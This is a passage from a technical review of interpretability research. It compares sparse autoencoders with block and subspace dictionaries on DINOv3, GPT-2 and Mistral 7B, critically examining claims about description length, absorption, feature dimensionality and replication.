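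Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. They also switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers, and found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Changing a fact usually took many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1 percent figure counts only concepts contributed at the same time, so more than 1 percent of neurons could still have different meanings in different contexts.

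### One job inside a larger subspace

A neuron can have one clear function and still be part of a multidimensional feature. Each of the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 would easily pass an audit like Cammarata's, but no single detector determines a curve's orientation. Bhalla and colleagues compare tiling to population codes in neuroscience, where each neuron responds to some values of a quantity and the group represents its exact value.

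Audits that focus on a neuron's strongest activations are particularly likely to miss this, because those activations make the neuron look like a simple detector. If a neuron's response to orientation is a Gaussian curve, it hardly changes near the preferred angle and changes fastest one standard deviation away, where it has dropped to 61 percent of its peak. Small differences in orientation therefore show up most clearly in moderate activations.

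Removing weak activations, as Tigges and colleagues did, doesn't show whether later layers use the neurons separately. They report that neurons have most of their influence at values above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But a neuron that responds only to weekdays would be active on far fewer than 3 percent of tokens, so even its moderate responses to neighboring days could be among its top 3 percent. To find out, researchers would have to change several related neurons together. They could move a group along the pattern it follows when the orientation changes, and compare the effect with that of same-sized changes that break the pattern.

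Separate single-direction features can also be mistaken for one multidimensional feature. A set of neurons with overlapping responses can trace a smooth curve even if each later neuron takes input from only one of them. The neuron audits show that many directions have recognizable roles, which a plot of principal components can't establish, but they don't show that each direction is used independently of its neighbors.

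### From text embeddings to chat models

Peng and colleagues have not tested their predictions on the inner layers of a language model. An embedding summarizes a whole text, which suits features such as "mentions cheese". Inner layers must also track quantities such as the number of characters in the current line, where the evidence for curves is stronger. Embeddings have no later layers to read individual directions, and a search engine usually compares two embeddings by their inner product, which stays the same if all embeddings are rotated together. So although matches between SAEs can show that a direction recurs in the data, it is hard to define what it would mean here for the network to compute with that direction.

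The texts may produce some of the agreement. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that SAEs and other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. A random network preserves some of the structure in its input, such as which words are common and which occur together, and separately trained SAEs might agree on that structure. Repeating the persistence tests on an untrained embedding model would show how much of the agreement depends on what the model has learned.

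A network may well contain both kinds of feature, as in the number helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark found. Because the persistence tests count atoms, thousands of topic directions would outweigh a few planes for dates and numbers, even if the model relied heavily on those planes for arithmetic.

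## Direction and subspace dictionaries compared on the same activations

Fel and colleagues trained direction and subspace dictionaries on the same activations from the vision model DINOv3, and Dalili and Mahdavi did the same for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Both groups report advantages for their own block methods. The size of these advantages depends on whether the two dictionaries are matched on number of units, number of coordinates or reconstruction error.

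### Why reconstruction error cannot decide

Any dictionary of two-dimensional blocks is also a dictionary of three-dimensional blocks whose third coordinate is always zero. For a fixed number of blocks, larger blocks therefore can't raise the lowest possible error, whatever the data. Fel and colleagues found that the error on DINOv3 fell with every increase in block size, in the number of blocks and in the number active at once.

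The advantage reverses if the comparison instead fixes the number of active coordinates. An SAE with 30 active atoms can reproduce any combination of 10 active three-dimensional blocks, if its latents can be negative. It can also combine atoms from more than 10 blocks, while the block dictionary is limited to 10.

Fel and colleagues therefore asked how accurate a reconstruction needs to be and how many bits it takes to reach that accuracy. To answer the first question, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear probes trained on the original activations. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped as long as the rounded activations kept 80 percent of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90 percent of the variance to keep 95 percent of its accuracy.

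### Counting bits

The second question uses the principle of *minimum description length*, which prefers the explanation that allows the shortest complete description of the data. Fel and colleagues add up four costs for each activation:

- The *support* says which blocks are active. Choosing k of G blocks costs log₂ of the number of possible choices.
- The *code* gives the coordinates inside the active blocks. A coordinate with variance σ² costs about ½·log₂(1 + σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the squared error that the accuracy target allows.
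- The *residual* is the part of the activation that the blocks miss. The same formula gives its cost.
- The *dictionary* itself has to be described once, and all activations share the cost. For 8,192 four-dimensional blocks in 768 dimensions, this comes to about 3 bits per activation if there are 100 million activations.

Blocks can save the most bits in specifying which units are active (the support). Choosing 10 of 1,000 three-dimensional blocks takes about 78 bits, while choosing 30 of 3,000 single atoms takes about 239. Both codes contain 30 coefficients, but one block label replaces three atom labels.

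This example assumes that an SAE needs three atoms wherever a block has three coordinates. An SAE that tiles a curve may use only one or two. With one atom per feature, it takes 94 bits to specify which 10 of the 3,000 atoms are active, and there are only 10 coefficients to encode. With two per feature, specifying the 20 active atoms takes 170 bits. The residual will usually be larger than with 30 atoms, so only a measurement can show which description is shorter.

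### Shortest descriptions on DINOv3

Fel and colleagues trained each of their three block-sparse featurizers in 96 settings, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, 8 to 64 active blocks, and block sizes from 1 to 32. A block size of 1 gives an SAE whose latents may be negative. For the Grassmannian version, with a target of 80 percent of the variance, larger blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every number of total and active blocks. The best block size was between 2 and 4, and it fell as the total number of blocks grew.

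However, each of these comparisons holds the number of units fixed, so encoding the support takes the same number of bits at every block size. The saving must come from the residual, because a dictionary with blocks of size 4 has four times as many vectors and active coordinates as the SAE it is compared with. A stricter test would give both dictionaries the same number of vectors. Choosing 16 of 8,192 four-dimensional blocks takes 164 bits. An SAE with the same number of vectors, 32,768, would need 196 bits to choose 16 active atoms and 664 to choose 64. The runs include all three settings, but the claim that blocks do better at every width and sparsity refers to dictionaries with equal numbers of units.

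The formula for the residual also favors dictionaries that reconstruct more accurately than the target requires. Error within the target should in principle add no bits, but the smooth formula that Fel and colleagues use adds half a bit per dimension when the error is exactly at the target, or 384 bits over 768 dimensions. They chose this formula to avoid sudden jumps as a variance crosses the target. Those 384 bits are more than twice the bits needed to specify which 16 blocks are active, so a larger block can shorten the description by removing error that was already small enough for the tasks.

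The best block size also depends on the method. For the vanilla version, whose free encoder makes it most similar to an ordinary SAE, the best size was between 1 and 3, so single directions were sometimes best or nearly so. The advantage of larger blocks was clearest for the Grassmannian version, but its baseline at size 1 is a more restricted SAE, whose encoder has to reuse the decoder's atoms. Fel and colleagues are more confident that moderate blocks generally work best than they are about any particular size, because the minima were shallow and they tried only a few sizes.

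### How many dimensions a block uses

To estimate how many of its dimensions a block uses, Fel and colleagues computed its *stable rank*, the total variance of its coordinates divided by the variance along the axis where they vary most. A block that varies along a single line has a stable rank of 1, and a uniform circle has a stable rank of 2. The mean over DINOv3 blocks leveled off near 3, even when each block had 16 dimensions. In their summary of the work, they conclude from about 32,000 blocks that most visual concepts are two- to four-dimensional.

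Stable rank can be low even for a block that uses every dimension. If one axis has variance 1 and the other 15 have variance 0.133 each, the total variance is 3 and so is the stable rank. Another measure, the *effective rank*, uses the whole distribution of variance and gives 11.5 for the same block. For real 16-dimensional blocks, the effective rank was about 10 in the vanilla and Grassmannian versions and about 3 in the group-lasso version. The figure of three dimensions therefore depends partly on the choice of measure.

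Stable rank also describes blocks rather than features, so a block that holds three unrelated directions can have a stable rank of 3. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* found that, on artificial data, some blocks absorbed up to three separate line segments. Blocks may also fill spare dimensions with something other than their main feature, as Dalili and Mahdavi's groups for one-dimensional features did. Measuring the stable rank of blocks trained on artificial single-direction features would show how far it rises above 1 when no feature is multidimensional.

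### Detecting image classes

Fel and colleagues also tested how well a single unit can detect each of the 1,000 image classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. They scored each unit by F1, which is high only if the unit finds most images of the class and raises few false alarms. The best single block had a higher F1 than the best SAE latent at every number of active units, and the gap grew with block size.

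The blocks had an advantage, though, because the researchers used the class labels to fit a direction inside the block for every class and block, and measured activations along it. An SAE latent has only one direction, so there was nothing to fit. A fairer baseline would fit a weighted sum of as many SAE latents as the block has coordinates. The test also doesn't show that classes need subspaces, since each successful detector was a single direction within a block.

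In another comparison, with 64 units active, maps of where each unit responded in an image were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions. Part of this difference comes from measuring a block's activity by its norm. If a block's coordinates change from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between neighboring patches, its norm stays at 1, but a map of either coordinate would change between 0 and 1. Smoothness may still make the maps easier to read, but it isn't independent evidence that a block matches one feature.

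### Absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi's comparisons concern *absorption*, a failure in which the latents that normally represent a feature are weak or inactive on some inputs, where other latents represent it instead. The mixed latents that Peng and colleagues call molecules can cause it. If the latent for "lion" also contains the direction for words beginning with "l", the general "l" latent can stay off for "lion", and someone using that general latent to find words beginning with "l" would miss it.

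To measure this for first letters, they train a probe to find each letter's direction in the activations and select the few latents that best predict the letter. *Mean absorption* is the average share of the letter's signal that other latents supply when the selected ones fall short. *Full absorption* is the percentage of words for which all the selected latents are off and another latent supplies at least 40 percent of the signal. They apply similar measures to ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and animals.

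In the main GPT-2 comparison, every dictionary had 24,576 vectors, with about 120 active coordinates per token, and was trained on 300 million tokens. The block method, SASA, divided its vectors into 4,096 groups of six, with 20 groups active per token. The SAEs were TopK and two variants of it, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

| Measure | SASA | Three SAEs |
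|---|---|---|
| First letters, mean absorption | 11.3 | 21.7 to 37.5 |
| First letters, full absorption | 8.7 | 21.4 to 35.0 |
| Concept families, mean absorption | 23.9 | 46.4 to 55.2 |
| Concept families, full absorption | 10.9 | 25.0 to 29.6 |
| Predicting the family member from at most six coordinates | 86.2 | 68.9 at best |
| Model performance kept after reconstruction | 98.7 | 99.6 to 99.7 |
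| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2 | 86.3 to 88.4 |

SASA's first-letter advantage depends on dictionary size and sparsity. Across three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in only four of nine cases. With 24,576 vectors and 60 active coordinates, for example, mean absorption was 9.1 percent for BatchTopK and 10.7 percent for SASA. SASA had the lowest full absorption in eight of the nine cases.

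SASA had the lowest mean absorption in all nine concept families, although one was practically a tie. But this test compares a whole group, counted as one unit, with single SAE latents. A group with six directions can represent both "weekday" and "Tuesday" without the test counting any absorption. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the group width from six to two, mean family absorption rose from 23.9 to 43.4 percent, close to the best SAE's. Wide groups may do well because they match real subspaces or because they are larger units. Scoring sets of six related SAE latents in the same way would help distinguish these explanations.

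Dalili and Mahdavi tested whether a unit that detects a family, such as weekdays, also encodes which member of the family is present. They trained a classifier to predict the member from the coordinates of one SASA group or up to six SAE latents. With up to 24 coordinates, accuracy rose to 94.8 percent for SASA and 86.7 percent for BatchTopK, so much of the information missing from the smaller sets of latents was spread over additional ones.

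The selection rule works against SAEs that have a separate latent for each member, because a unit qualified only if it was active on at least half of the family's examples. If all seven days are about equally common, a latent that detects only Tuesdays is active on about a seventh of the examples and can't qualify. Six perfect day latents would be enough to identify every day, since none of them would be active on the seventh, but the test would exclude them all. The result therefore shows that SASA groups both detect a family and distinguish its members, but not that SAE latents lack the information.

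### The reconstruction cost

The model performance score in the table measures how well GPT-2 still predicts the next token when its activations are replaced with their reconstructions. A score of 100 means the model predicts as well as before, and 0 means it predicts as badly as when the activations are set to zero. SASA lost 1.3 points, three to four times as much as the SAEs did.

In the runs with 12,288 vectors, a TopK SAE with only 30 active latents scored 98.7 percent on reconstruction quality, and SASA with 120 active coordinates scored 98.5 percent. Although reconstruction was about the same, SASA did better on the other tests. Its mean family absorption, where lower is better, was 25.5 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for the SAE. Its accuracy at predicting members was 78.2 percent, compared with 51.6 percent.

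The same two runs give a rough estimate of description length in a language model. Choosing 20 of SASA's 2,048 groups takes 159 bits, and choosing 30 of the SAE's 12,288 latents takes 300. But SASA then requires encoding 120 numbers instead of 30. If the residuals need the same number of bits and each number takes more than about 1.6 bits, the SAE has the shorter description. So the shorter descriptions that Fel and colleagues found for blocks in DINOv3 may not hold for GPT-2.

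### Months in Mistral 7B

For Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with the SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained. Mean first-letter absorption was 25.9 percent for SASA and 66.1 percent for the SAE, and full absorption was 4.4 and 17.0 percent. SASA also had slightly better reconstruction. However, the SAE was an older type with about 285 latents active per token, whereas SASA had 80 active coordinates. In the GPT-2 tests, BatchTopK's mean absorption rose from 9.1 to 32.4 percent as the number of active latents rose from 60 to 240, so the difference in sparsity could explain part of SASA's advantage in absorption.

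The rule that selected the 77 latents for month names from this SAE selected eight groups from SASA. The twelve latents that dominate the ring of months supplied 28 percent of the 77 latents' total activation on month names. Two SASA groups dominated, supplying 67 percent of the eight groups' total norm. Within the stronger group, the average positions of the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order.

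These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Each group has eight coordinates, so the two dominant groups have 16 in total, compared with twelve dominant latents. The two groups are also a quarter of the selected groups, while the twelve latents are only 16 percent of the selected latents. SASA does concentrate the months in fewer units, but it needs more than one group to represent them.

Steering experiments show that these groups affect the model's output. Removing the month group's subspace from the activation lowered the total probability of month names from 86.1 to 40.9 percent in sentences that called for one. Removing random subspaces of the same size had no effect. Adding the group's average contribution for month names, at twice its normal strength, raised that probability from 5.6 to 78.7 percent in other sentences. However, this average is a single direction, and the experiment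 measured only whether the model would name some month. Dalili and Mahdavi did not run the same tests with SAE latents.

### Replications and repeated training

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* describes an independent test of the Grassmannian method on artificial data similar to Fel and colleagues' data. On average, the best block reproduced 77 percent of a feature's variance, compared with 36 percent for an SAE with the same number of parameters. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to as much as 65 percent. When some features tended to occur together, the block method still scored 77 percent, but the best score from grouping fell to 59 percent.

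The block score is well below the 93 to 97 percent that Fel and colleagues reported for their best settings. The researchers used one setting for this comparison, but changing the number of blocks did not stop features from splitting, and allowing more active blocks made the splitting worse. When a feature split, its two blocks were usually nearly perpendicular and covered different directions of the feature.

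Across ten training runs with different random seeds, line segments, spheres, helices and tori were almost always recovered in a single block, while other shapes were recovered this way in only some runs. Every feature had its own block in at least one run, so no shape was impossible to recover. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature, increased the share of well-recovered features from 77 to 90 percent.

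In the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were split across several three-dimensional blocks. Removing blocks had a clear effect on a chosen set of features only when quite a few were removed at once. If such splitting is typical, the stable rank of a single block can underestimate a feature's dimension.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence about how the random seed affects SAEs trained on a language model in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 layer and checked how often each atom had a close match in the other runs. Most atoms recurred in nearly every run. A smaller group recurred in almost none, but together these unstable atoms spanned much the same subspace in every run. In artificial data with features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual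 directions.

This fits the idea that some features have no preferred axes. But the shared subspace had an effective rank of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768 dimensions, far larger than a two-dimensional plane for weekdays, and Gerasimov and colleagues did not train block dictionaries to test whether it divides into small blocks that recur. Removing many of the unstable atoms hardly changed the reconstructions or GPT-2's predictions, while removing a quarter as many stable atoms did much more damage. Most of what these SAEs reconstruct in GPT-2 therefore comes from atoms that individually recur.

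### What it takes to read a block

An SAE latent gives one number per input, and its strongest examples often suggest a label. A block's norm can be interpreted the same way, but interpreting the block's coordinates takes another step because their axes are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues apply PCA to the block's contributions and color each image patch by its position along the first three components. This gives reproducible axes only if the variances along them differ, and on a uniform circle they are equal.

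Even good axes still have to be interpreted. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace doesn't automatically give meaningful coordinates and that their interpretations often rely on manual inspection. One of their GPT-2 groups responds to weekdays, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. To display the months as a ring, they fitted a projection that moves the twelve monthly averages toward evenly spaced points in calendar order. With six coordinates and twelve points, such a fit could explain about half of the variation even if the coordinates were random.

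The lower accuracy of written descriptions in the table points to the same problem. A language model wrote a description of each unit from examples, then used it to predict which new passages would activate the unit. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group containing several related values is harder to summarize in one description. However, an auditor would have 4,096 groups to review instead of 24,576 latents.

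The researcher must also choose the block size, and different tests favor different sizes. With 12,288 vectors and 30 active coordinates, reducing SASA's groups from six dimensions to two lowered mean first-letter absorption from 14.9 to 7.7 percent but raised mean family absorption from 7.9 to 19.3 percent. Mixing block sizes failed with all four selection rules that *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* tested. Under one rule, three-dimensional blocks captured most of the line segments because their norms tended to be larger. Correcting for size caused one-dimensional blocks to be selected too often. A better assignment of features to blocks would have reduced the error, but training did not find it, because moving a feature out of the wrong block increases the error for a long time before reducing it.
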